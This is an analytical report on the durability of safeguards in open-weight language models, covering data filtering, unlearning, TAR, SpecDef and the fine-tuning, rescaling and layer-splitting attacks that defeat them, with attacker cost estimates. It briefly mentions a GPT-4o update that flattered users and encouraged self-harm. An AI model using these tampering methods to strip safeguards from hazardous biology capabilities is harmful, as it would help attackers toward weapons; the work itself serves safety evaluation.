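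Some of the gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 arithmetic operations the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less. The paper's results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year when extrapolated to much larger runs. That is well below Ho's guess, though the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of that scale. An attacker who uses better software to spend less moves to smaller runs, where those improvements help less. So the cost of Evo 2 probably falls toward $10,000 more slowly than a constant yearly rate suggests.

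This attacker's hardware prices are also less smooth than the trend. Epoch AI's 49% averages a flat stretch until mid-2024 and a sharp rise afterward, and it is based on what companies pay to buy chips, whereas a small group would rent them. H100 rents had risen 40% by the time SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published *The Great GPU Shortage* in spring 2026. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. These swings hardly matter over ten years, but they can move a projected date by a year or so.

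There is little evidence about genome models themselves, but it suggests that the cost of training them is falling fast. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) presents a genome model trained on 200 billion nucleotides, about 46 times fewer than Evo 2. It uses 2.9 billion weights at a time, compared with Evo 2's 40 billion. As a rule of thumb, training compute grows with the amount of data times the number of active weights, so the new model would have needed about 650 times less compute, or something like $15,000 at Evo 2's prices. It beat Evo 2 at telling primate DNA from that of other mammals and did well on several other standard tests. But these tests measure how well a model recognises and classifies DNA, and a biosecurity expert would worry about whether it can design a working genome. The results therefore don't show that $15,000 now buys another Evo 2.

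I infer from this that the cost of rebuilding the capability would fall to $100,000 within roughly a few years, or a decade if only hardware improved.

Either way, the ceiling comes down after release without anybody attacking the safeguard.

### When labour costs more than computing

The table covers only the cost of computing. If a rebuild takes four engineers six months at $200,000 a year each, their pay comes to $400,000. That is about 4% of the total when the computing costs $10 million, and 80% when it costs $100,000. So for anyone who has to hire the team, R levels off near the cost of the team, unless that falls too, and does not reach $100,000 on the dates above.

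The cost is falling because AI agents can do a growing share of machine-learning engineering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this: contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Those contributors are experts with good tools, so the figure doesn't show what a novice could do with an agent. Agents are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models.

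Refusals by AI agents are unlikely to slow this down much. An agent that refuses to help with a weapon has little reason to refuse to set up a training run on public genomes, since hundreds of laboratories want the same thing. Agents also make tampering easier, so C falls along with R, and a safeguard that is strong because removing it takes expertise gets weaker as agents improve.

For biological weapons, R covers only the cost of the model. Someone who wants to make a pathogen must also pay for a laboratory, materials and skilled staff, and none of the trends above makes those cheaper. These costs may stop attackers with small budgets more effectively than the price of computing does. But an attacker who can afford the laboratory is unlikely to give up over another $10,000 for the model.

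## How close do existing safeguards come to that limit?

Most experiments on safeguards count training steps or tokens but not data or wages, so the easiest comparison with R is in computing. A token takes about the same amount of computing in fine-tuning as in pretraining on the same network. Dividing the tokens an attacker needs for fine-tuning by the tokens the developer used for pretraining therefore gives roughly the attack's computing as a share of what training the model again would take. This share is near 0% for an unprotected model and would be near 100% for a lock that left distillation as the cheapest attack.

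The share excludes the attacker's costs for data and skill. It also understates a safeguard's strength when someone could rebuild the capability for less than the cost of a full pretraining run, which is usually the case. But the published results vary by a factor of more than a thousand, so a crude measure is good enough.

### Suppressed knowledge comes back, missing knowledge has to be taught

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are the weakest. In the paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues attacked nine of them, all on Llama models with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on questions from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test that Tamirisa and colleagues used, and scored it on 255 other questions from the same test. The models started between 20% and 34%, where guessing gets 25%. At the highest learning rate, all nine passed 60%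 within 20 to 66 steps, and the slowest was one that its developers had trained against simulated attacks. Each step used six questions, so the attacker needed about 120 to 400 questions.

Four hundred quiz questions are too few to teach a model virology. Some of the gain may come from the models learning how the benchmark's writers phrase correct answers, but there is cleaner evidence that the knowledge was already there. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when the forbidden subject comes up. The protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology. Those articles can't have taught the model the biology it was tested on, so it must have kept that knowledge. Their filtered models scored no better on the biology questions after the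 same fine-tuning.

Unlearning suppresses facts but leaves most of the network that encodes them in place. Fine-tuning on examples about any virus helps undo the same suppression, so a few dozen steps on some facts bring back others that the attacker never supplied. After filtered pretraining, there is no single suppression to undo, and fine-tuning on one virus helps only a little with the next. Teaching the model should still take far less compute than training it again, because it starts with what it learned from the data the filter left in, including English, laboratory vocabulary and ordinary cell biology.

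### Filtering at 6.9 billion weights

The main evidence that filtering holds up comes from an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Each run took about five days on 128 H100 chips. They built the keyword list by using a larger language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology, and kept 6,178 of the terms. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to flag, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

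The "strong" filter deletes every flagged document. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion, which contain much more science, it keeps flagged documents that the classifier labels harmless. This cuts deletions at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96% of documents. Using the classifier at both stages takes the most computing of any version, but adds only 0.83% to a training run's total.

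The effect was hard to measure because a model can sometimes pick the right answer on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the benchmark's 1,273 multiple-choice questions right. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

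| Test (guessing gets 25% on the first two) | Unfiltered (%) | Strong filter (%) | Weak filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 harder questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general-ability tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. But the unfiltered model was weak. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size scored 72%. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise learn much more.

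In the attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 24,453 biology papers from PubMed. Each run made two passes through the papers, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the pretraining tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, updating all the weights in two runs and using LoRA in the other two. Among the safeguards they compared, the filtered models were the most resistant in all their tampering tests but one. The exception was an attack on the model's activations, which worked only when the model could see the answer options.

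Ten thousand steps was far more than most earlier work had tried, but the run took only 17 hours on two chips, which a person could rent for about $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the cost of data, and point out that building WMDP cost over $200,000. That figure is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because it covers expert-written questions as well as texts, and the papers in this attack came from a public database. Genuinely dangerous material may be much harder to collect, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it an attack would need.

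To test the filtered models' known weakness to information in the prompt, the team produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from, and adding it to a filtered model combined the strengths of both. The combination still failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts. The team also tried to make filtered models misinformed, rather than just ignorant, by training them on deliberately false biology, but this often raised their scores on the real questions.

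### Why a later attack took 126 steps

Six months later, Rosati and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on the strongly filtered model and the nine other safeguards. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps, compared with about 10 for an unfiltered Llama. At a rate one-third as high, it had reached only 48% when the run ended at 510 steps. The 126-step and 10,000-step results don't conflict, because the two teams measured quite different things.

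| | August 2025 attack | February 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
| Length | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Up to 510 steps of six questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | Several, from 0.000001 to 0.00003 |
| Scored on | Questions that are hard to guess | 255 questions from the whole benchmark |
| Threshold | None; compared with the same model unfiltered | 60% |
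| Unfiltered comparison | The same model without the filter | A Llama model |

The training data probably matters most. In 126 steps the model saw 756 questions, less than one pass through the set and perhaps 100,000 tokens. That is about 0.00002% of its pretraining, against 0.06% for the longer attack. Token for token, questions are much better than papers at preparing a model for more questions by the same writers, partly because they teach patterns in how the benchmark is written as well as its biology. The filtered model started at 41%, below the score from always picking the longest answer, so it could gain a good deal without learning any biology. General exam practice doesn't explain the gain, though. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on nearly 99,000 questions from a different exam, its score on the harder WMDP-Bio questions rose by only about 2 points.

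The success threshold, by contrast, inflates the 126-step figure. The unfiltered version of the same model scores 53% on the full benchmark, and the retest counted an attack as successful only if it raised the filtered model above that score. The gap between 10 and 126 steps is also a poor measure of what filtering adds, because the Llama model had trained on far more text and probably already knew most of the answers.

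The learning rate also matters, since the retest changed only that and the lower rate fell short. But it probably explains less of the gap between the two papers. The original attack used a rate between the one that failed in the retest and the one that worked, and it ran for twenty times as many steps, which gave it more time to make up for a slower rate. Neither team changed only the training data or only the threshold, so how much each contributed is a judgement.

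In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacking the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart in the same way. The unfiltered model reached 60% on its training questions after 125 steps and the filtered one after 150. The gap was wider on questions they had not trained on, where the unfiltered model scored 60% and the filtered one 45% after 293 steps.

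The team then rescaled some of the filtered model's attention weights. This quick change needs no training and leaves every output the same, but it alters how the weights respond to training. The filtered model now also took 125 steps, and its score on new questions rose to 54%. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for such changes.

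That conclusion goes slightly further than the results support. A model can reach 60% on the training questions by memorising them, and on new questions the filtered model still trailed by 6 points. With only three runs per model and a spread of 2 to 5 points, that gap could be real or noise. The headline comparison also applies the helpful rescaling only to the filtered model, whereas a real attacker could look for one that speeds up either model. The attack again used quiz questions, so it is weak evidence of how long it would take to teach the material from papers.

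The paper's theoretical point is stronger. Filtering makes the weights statistically independent of the deleted documents, but that independence does not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues construct a small model that contains no information about the forbidden answers and still learns them in a single training step.

### Relearning cost and model size

The models that matter have far more than 6.9 billion weights. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues left the question of how filtering changes with scale to future work, and Casper and colleagues still called it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Two studies from 2026 measure the effect of scale, both using medicine as the forbidden subject because small models are too weak to show dangerous capabilities.

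Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from pretraining token by token, because deleting whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text and misses medical sentences in articles about something else. They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens using the words on both sides, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The stricter version of the method replaces each marked token with a blank and never trains the model to predict it. They tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

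The largest token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering the fraction was 1/30, and both effects grew with scale. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, a neighbouring subject.

The figure of 7,000 measures how far behind the model starts, not how much training an attacker needs to catch up. The attacker has a network that already reads well and can train it on medical papers alone. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on PubMed until they matched the unfiltered model, the 1.8-billion-weight model with blanked tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as one protected by the unlearning method RMU. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as many as RMU. For every method, relearning took a smaller share of pretraining as models got larger,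 and that share fell fastest for unlearning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the token counts in *DETER*. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many PubMed tokens it took for each model to match an unfiltered one, using the learning rate that favoured the attacker. The last row of the table follows from their rule of about 20 pretraining tokens per weight.

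| Thousands of tokens needed to relearn, by model size | 113M weights | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170 | 170 | 160 | 150 |
| Token filtering | 160 | 180 | 180 | 230 |
| Document filtering with suppression in pretraining | 390 | 470 | 1,580 | 2,090 |
| Pretraining tokens (thousands) | 2.3 million | 4.5 million | 10.4 million | 20.6 million |

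With document filtering, the number of tokens used in the attack stays flat or falls slightly while the model and its pretraining grow ninefold, so the attack's share of pretraining drops from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Suppression during pretraining does much better. The attack's share stays between 0.01% and 0.02%, even though the largest model had a milder setting to protect its general ability. That model lost some performance in biology, though less than with token filtering at the same size.

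Even the best of these numbers is small in absolute terms. The papers used in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335, few enough for a student to download in an afternoon.

A filtered model withstood 305 million tokens in one study and fell to 100,000 in another. Much of the difference comes from how success is defined. Glarou and Jaggi count an attack as successful when the model predicts PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model does. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model can catch up partly by adapting to the style of medical papers. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models recovered more slowly. After an attack equal to 0.08% of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens, the largest was still behind the model that was only filtered.

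Researchers have now measured how the amount of training needed to relearn a forbidden subject changes with model size, but only up to 1.8 billion weights. Kimi K3, the kind of model people worry about, is about 1,500 times larger than that. The experiments also used a stand-in for the forbidden subject, and the attack was always fine-tuning on papers, without the rescaling that helped against the 6.9-billion-weight model. Extending the trend to models as large as Kimi K3 would be a guess, but for plain document filtering, at least, the trend so far is discouraging.

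### A larger model with a web browser

The best-known test on a much larger model is the one behind OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss offered attackers only a small head start. It examined how dangerous the model could be made rather than how well its safeguards resisted removal. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. For biology, OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag contests, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

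The attacked gpt-oss was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its own "High" risk level in both fields. The attacked model was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. Few outside attackers could match OpenAI's staff and training methods, so this was a more serious attempt than the academic ones. But it measured how capable the model could become, without showing how much training the attack needed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI published no count of steps or examples, so the attack can't be placed on the scale used here.

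Casper and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as a case in which filtering, as applied to gpt-oss, proved ineffective. It is hard to say why, they add, because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. One plausible reason is the web browser, since a model that can look things up gets the missing text through its prompt, the same route that defeated filtering in the experiment with abstracts. The filtered topic may also have been too narrow, because Casper and colleagues report that filtering has not produced durable safeguards for niche scientific topics, as opposed to whole fields.

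## Why do defences built against one training procedure fail against another?

A safeguard built into published weights must survive every procedure an attacker has the resources to run, because the attacker needs only one that works. Developers can test a safeguard against only a finite number of procedures, and surviving those does not logically guarantee that it will survive any other.

A defence built against a sample of training procedures can fail because attackers don't draw theirs from the same source. They see the finished weights, try different procedures, and keep whatever works. Machine learning usually copes well with new cases when they come from the same source as the training sample, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given new ones.

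Suppose an attacker can choose among ten learning rates, four optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into updates), three ways of varying the learning rate during a run, five datasets, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. A developer who tests 28 of the 1,200 possible combinations has covered about 2% of them. Even if the safeguard stops all but 12, an attacker who tries combinations in random order will find one that works after about 92 attempts on average, or $460 at $5 a run. Anyone who learns which combination worked can then repeat the attack for $5.

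### TAR, a defence trained on simulated attacks

The clearest documented case is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains a model against simulated attackers.

TAR has two stages. The first is ordinary unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward random noise. The second consists of 750 rounds of rehearsal. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has recovered. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In full, the method minimises

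λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures what the attacker gets, L_retain protects general ability, the two λ values set the balance between them, and E is an average over the simulated attacks. TAR therefore improves its average result against a sample of attacks, but the attack cost C depends only on the cheapest attack that succeeds.

Tamirisa and colleagues designed L_TR to make the attacked model spread its guesses evenly over the possible next tokens, and in training this held for all 64 steps of the attack. An earlier approach was to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. In their tests, this taught the model to raise the loss sharply during the attacker's first few steps, after which the loss came back down and the attack proceeded.

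In the final version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested a defended Llama model of 8 billion weights with 26 attacks, each 500 steps long by default. Its average score on the hazardous biology questions afterwards was 35%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61% to 66% for four other safeguards. Averaged across the three hazardous subjects they tested, the defence also lowered the model's score on unrelated exam subjects by 10.6 points.

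The individual results differ quite a bit from the average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks ended at 30% or below, close to guessing, but four ended between 60% and 68%. An attacker who knows about the best of these four gets within 3 points of the undefended model, so the 18 failures don't protect the model from that attacker.

### What happened when other people attacked it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the attacks from the 2024 paper on the weights TAR's developers had released, using the developers' own code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. The 2024 paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, at about 45%. Those figures were within the range Qi and colleagues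 saw, but the best run of each attack passed 60%.

A researcher who averages five attack runs may conclude that a safeguard mostly holds, but an attacker can simply keep the best of the five resulting models. If an attack works one time in five, the safeguard makes it about five times as expensive, which is only a little protection when a run costs a few dollars.

Qi and colleagues made other, equally minor changes. The attacks became more reliable when they replaced the original training code with a widely used public version, or changed how the learning rate rose and fell during a run. Fine-tuning on harmless text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also recovered most of the model's score on hazardous questions, so TAR had not removed the knowledge. An earlier release of TAR failed without any retraining. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the testers put the questions in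 Llama's usual chat format and read the model's written answers. A later release fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

The learning-rate result also suggests why TAR worked when it did. The gradients on TAR's weights were very large in the first few steps, which made the first updates too large, so the loss spiked and the model broke. Smaller early steps avoided the spike, and the loss then fell smoothly. Qi and colleagues suspect that the protection relied on this early instability, which resembles the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their loss to avoid.

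Qi and colleagues found that Representation Noising, another 2024 defence, had the same weakness as TAR. Its developers had tested it without shuffling the training examples, so every repeated run gave the same result. With shuffling on, the most damaging of five runs did about as much damage to the defended model as to an undefended one at two of the three learning rates. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

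The TAR paper's claims became more modest between versions. The 2024 abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" and that "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem". The final abstract says "hundreds of steps" and "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". The defence is also meant to stop a weaker attacker, who trains for about 500 steps instead of 1,000 to 5,000. The final paper thanks Qi and four of his co-authors for useful discussions. It also says that TAR is sensitive to which attacks the developer samples in training, and suggests that targeted patches could easily fix the gaps. Perhaps they could, but only for attacks that somebody has already found.

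A small change in the training procedure can defeat a defence. In a 2026 retest by Rosati and colleagues, a model defended with TAR scored 31% on hazardous biology after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% in about 126 steps.

Qi and colleagues want developers to say which attacks a defence withstands; they don't conclude that such defences are worthless. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, is certified to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the rating covers and what it leaves out. A claim to resist "fine-tuning" in general covers a huge range of procedures, and a developer who makes it should expect somebody to try the ones the developer didn't test.

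### Testing many defences against many attacks

One remedy is to search for the strongest attack before claiming that a defence works. TamperBench, a testing toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, automates this search. For each pairing of a model and an attack, it tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result within a 10% limit on lost usefulness. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had defended. Every model scored above 0.74 on their 0-to-1 harmfulness scale under at least one attack.

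TAR did better than most, lowering the worst result by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general exam, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, with the settings the original papers recommended. None withstood the full set of attacks. Two made the Llama models much less useful, cutting their exam scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness was still 0.70 or more after malicious attacks.

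In their most informative experiment, they tuned defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They first found the most effective version of this attack against each undefended model, then adjusted the settings of a defence called Booster to resist it as well as possible. On Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, harmfulness after the weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning gave almost no improvement against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, after which every tuned and untuned defence in this experiment ended at 0.82 or higher.

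The tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they don't cover safeguards such as filtered pretraining, which aim to keep harmful knowledge out of the model. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but shorter tests on larger models gave no sign that size helps. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

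*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) both report that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning also fail against attacks that involve no training.

### Why curvature limits the speed of training

Another remedy is to find something that slows every kind of training, instead of sampling attacks. SpecDef tries to do this by inflating parts of a model's weights and cancelling the change in a neighbouring layer. Rosati and colleagues wanted a defence backed by a proof, and they ended up proving a limit on their approach.

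The earlier estimate that one training step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖² ignores curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. With curvature included, the change in the loss after one step is at most about

−η‖∇L‖² + ½κη²‖∇L‖²

where κ is the largest curvature in any direction. The second term overtakes the first once η passes 2/κ, and from then on a step can make the loss worse. The best guaranteed improvement comes at η = 1/κ. Doubling the curvature therefore halves the learning rate that an attacker can safely use.

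This can matter a lot even in a model with just two weights, x and y. Suppose the loss is ½(κx² + y²), which is lowest when both weights are zero. If κ is 1, a learning rate of 1 gets there in one step. If κ is a million, the loss is so steep in x that any rate above 0.000002 makes x overshoot further on each step. That limit also slows y, even though the loss isn't steep in y. At a rate of 0.000001, x reaches zero in one step, but y moves only a millionth of the remaining distance on each step and takes about 693,000 steps to get halfway.

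For smooth losses in general, the standard guarantee is that training finishes within

T = (κD/ε)²

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to a solution and ε is how flat the loss must be before the run counts as finished. With the fastest method that uses only slopes, on a bowl-shaped loss, T grows with the square root of κ instead. A millionfold increase in curvature then multiplies the guarantee by 1,000 in the best case and by a trillion in the general one. These formulas give a number of steps that is certain to be enough, so a real attack may need fewer.

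A developer who wants T to be large can try to increase D, or to start the model in a bad valley that training can't leave. Rosati and colleagues think neither will work. Pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push them away failed. Bad valleys seem to be rare in large networks, and random noise in training can move a model out of them. The remaining option is to change κ.

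### How SpecDef raises curvature, and how well it worked

SpecDef would replace a layer that doubles its input with two layers, one that multiplies by 2 million and another that multiplies by one millionth. The output is the same. But if training then changes the second number by 0.001, the output shifts by 2,000 times the input, whereas the same change to the original layer would shift it by only 0.001 times the input. The loss is now extremely sensitive to small changes in that weight, which is what high curvature means.

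Real layers are matrices, which stretch their input by different amounts in different directions. In most tests, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest stretches in each of five randomly chosen layers by a factor α. They prove that the curvature of the loss is at least proportional to a matrix's largest stretch. The constant depends on how well neighbouring layers line up and can be small, so a developer still has to check the effect by experiment. Many language models stop learning once the learning rate drops below about 0.000001, so α must be large enough to push the highest stable rate below that.

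With AdamW, a standard optimiser, and α = 10,000, the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss broke down under LoRA attacks, as the unlearned Llama had. A model has broken down when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has at least doubled. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded in about 190 to 580 steps. Rosati and colleagues count the breakdown as a success for the defence, which it is as long as the attacker has no better method. But the attacker loses only the computation used and can try again from the original download.

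An attacker could use an optimiser that estimates curvature and adjusts its steps. Of the three tested, Sophia broke down in every run at α = 1,000, AdaHessian in every run at α = 10,000, and Muon, which lasted longest, in every run at α = 100,000. All three rely on approximations that were too crude for curvature this extreme, but such optimisers undid earlier defences very easily.

Smaller multipliers can help the attacker. At its highest learning rate, Muon took about 316 steps to reach 60% on the biology questions without SpecDef and about 140 with α = 1,000. This happens because inflated weights produce larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps stay stable. A developer who chose α by testing only one optimiser could release a model that is easier to retrain than the original.

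### Undoing it by taking roots

The attacker's best response is still to split each inflated layer into k layers that share the inflation. Rosati and colleagues prove that this always works for the networks they consider. If a network has n layers and the largest stretch in any of them is M, adding at most (k − 1)n layers reduces the largest stretch to M^(1/k). If every layer needs splitting, the model becomes about k times larger.

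The earlier example, with α at one million and three layers with a factor of 100 each, was one of several that Rosati and colleagues tried on a single inflated layer of the Llama model. The table gives the approximate factor left in each piece and the number of steps the model took to relearn the biology. Without inflation or splitting, the model took about 80 steps.

| Layers after the split (k) | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
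|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000, breaks down | 1,000,000, breaks down | 1,000,000,000, breaks down |
| 2 | 316, 130 steps | 1,000, breaks down | 31,623, breaks down |
| 3 | 46, 80 steps | 100, 100 steps | 1,000, breaks down |
| 4 | 18, 30 steps | 32, 30 steps | 178, 30 steps |

Training worked whenever the factor left in each piece was 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more, whatever the initial α. The developer therefore has to square α to force the attacker to double k.

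Inflating every layer makes the attack harder, because moderate factors in many layers multiply together and the attacker has to reduce each one further. In the test on the small model, whose refusals an attacker could otherwise remove in ten steps, SpecDef increased the number of weights from 360 million to 876 million. The attacker then had to enlarge the model fourfold for α = 100,000, about sixfold for one million and tenfold for ten million. The largest attacked model had 4.99 billion weights, which is closer to six times 876 million than ten times, perhaps because the attack left some layers alone. At 7.5 seconds per step for that model, 100 steps take less than 13 minutes.

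A developer could not keep raising α indefinitely, because the 32-bit numbers common in training can't go much above 10^38. On the measured figures, that would limit k to a few dozen, and the attack would still need little computing compared with pretraining. The short attack on the filtered model used about 0.00002% of its pretraining compute, and the same attack on a model forty times larger would use less than 0.001%. For a very large model, memory would be a harder problem for the attacker than computing. Splitting every layer of Kimi K3 six ways would give an attacker about 17 trillion weights to hold, which would rule out hobbyists but not a well-funded organisation.

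An attacker can undo SpecDef itself more simply, by merging the paired layers. The theorem matters because a future defence might disguise the inflation so that an attacker couldn't find the pairs, and roots would work on that too.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The result assumes that the input data is bounded, as text and images are. It also assumes that every part of the network other than the weight matrices has limited slope and curvature, which Rosati and colleagues argue is roughly true of standard designs, including the transformers used for language models. Under these assumptions, they prove that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, and that splitting layers brings it back down. The theorem therefore covers any defence that works by inflating weights, including future ones. A later version of SpecDef might slow training only on dangerous subjects,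 which would be much better for honest users, but the same attack would apply if it did so by inflating weight matrices.

Rosati and colleagues claim that any method that works by prolonging harmful training is open to this attack. The theorems alone don't support a claim that strong, because it also assumes that distance and bad valleys are no use to a developer. The evidence for that assumption comes from past experiments and theory about typical networks. The assumption is a reasonable bet, but somebody could still find an exception.

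The theorem also doesn't explain why the older defences failed. Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of several of them and found stretches no larger than about 15, much like those of an ordinary model, so these defences had not inflated the curvature. They may instead have made the loss unusually flat for the hazardous data, which left training little slope to follow. The paper shows by experiment that flatness is even easier to undo.

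The theorem does not cover some defences. The lock that Sakamoto and colleagues built makes each training step use more memory, while the theorem concerns how many steps an attacker needs. Filtered pretraining relies on the weights lacking certain knowledge, although a similar rescaling of weights did speed up relearning in the October 2026 test. A network with unusual components whose slopes have no limit would break the second assumption, but a developer would have to show that it could still be trained. Rosati and colleagues look for guarantees elsewhere, such as in hardware that verifies what it is running and cryptographic methods that let a person use a function without being able to change it.

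## What follows from the fact that published weights cannot be patched?

Patches work for ordinary software because the people who install them are the people at risk. If someone finds a way round a safeguard in published weights, the attacker is the one who would have to install the patch. A developer who had released a model protected by SpecDef could respond to the root-splitting attack only by publishing a second model with a better defence, and everyone with a copy of the first could keep using it.

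Patches still help honest users. A hospital that built a note-taking tool on a faulty model will want the repaired version, if it hears about it. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update to an open model reaches only downstream developers who choose to adopt it. Their framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and from Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

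### The developer moves once

Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. They don't report a similar fault in it, but if one had come to light, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page but couldn't have changed or recalled the copies people already had.

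So the developer of an open model chooses a safeguard on one day, knowing the attacks of that day, and attackers choose theirs on any later day. The price they face at date t is

C_t = the smallest cost, at the prices of date t, of any procedure known by then that wins the game

The attack cost C counts procedures that nobody has found yet, while C_t counts only the known ones, so C_t is what a real attacker would pay. At constant prices, C_t can't rise, because the weights stay the same and public procedures stay public. Computing also gets cheaper over the years, which tends to lower C_t, though chip rents can jump for a few months.

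The timeline below uses invented figures and starts from the earlier example of a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove.

| Months after release | Event | Computing | Text | Expert's time | C_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes the weights | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 8 | Somebody posts a suitable collection of text | $40,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| 14 | A paper describes settings that need a tenth of the steps | $4,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $54,000 |
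| 20 | AI agents can do most of the expert's work | $4,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| 26 | One attacker uploads the altered model | $0 | $0 | $0 | A download |

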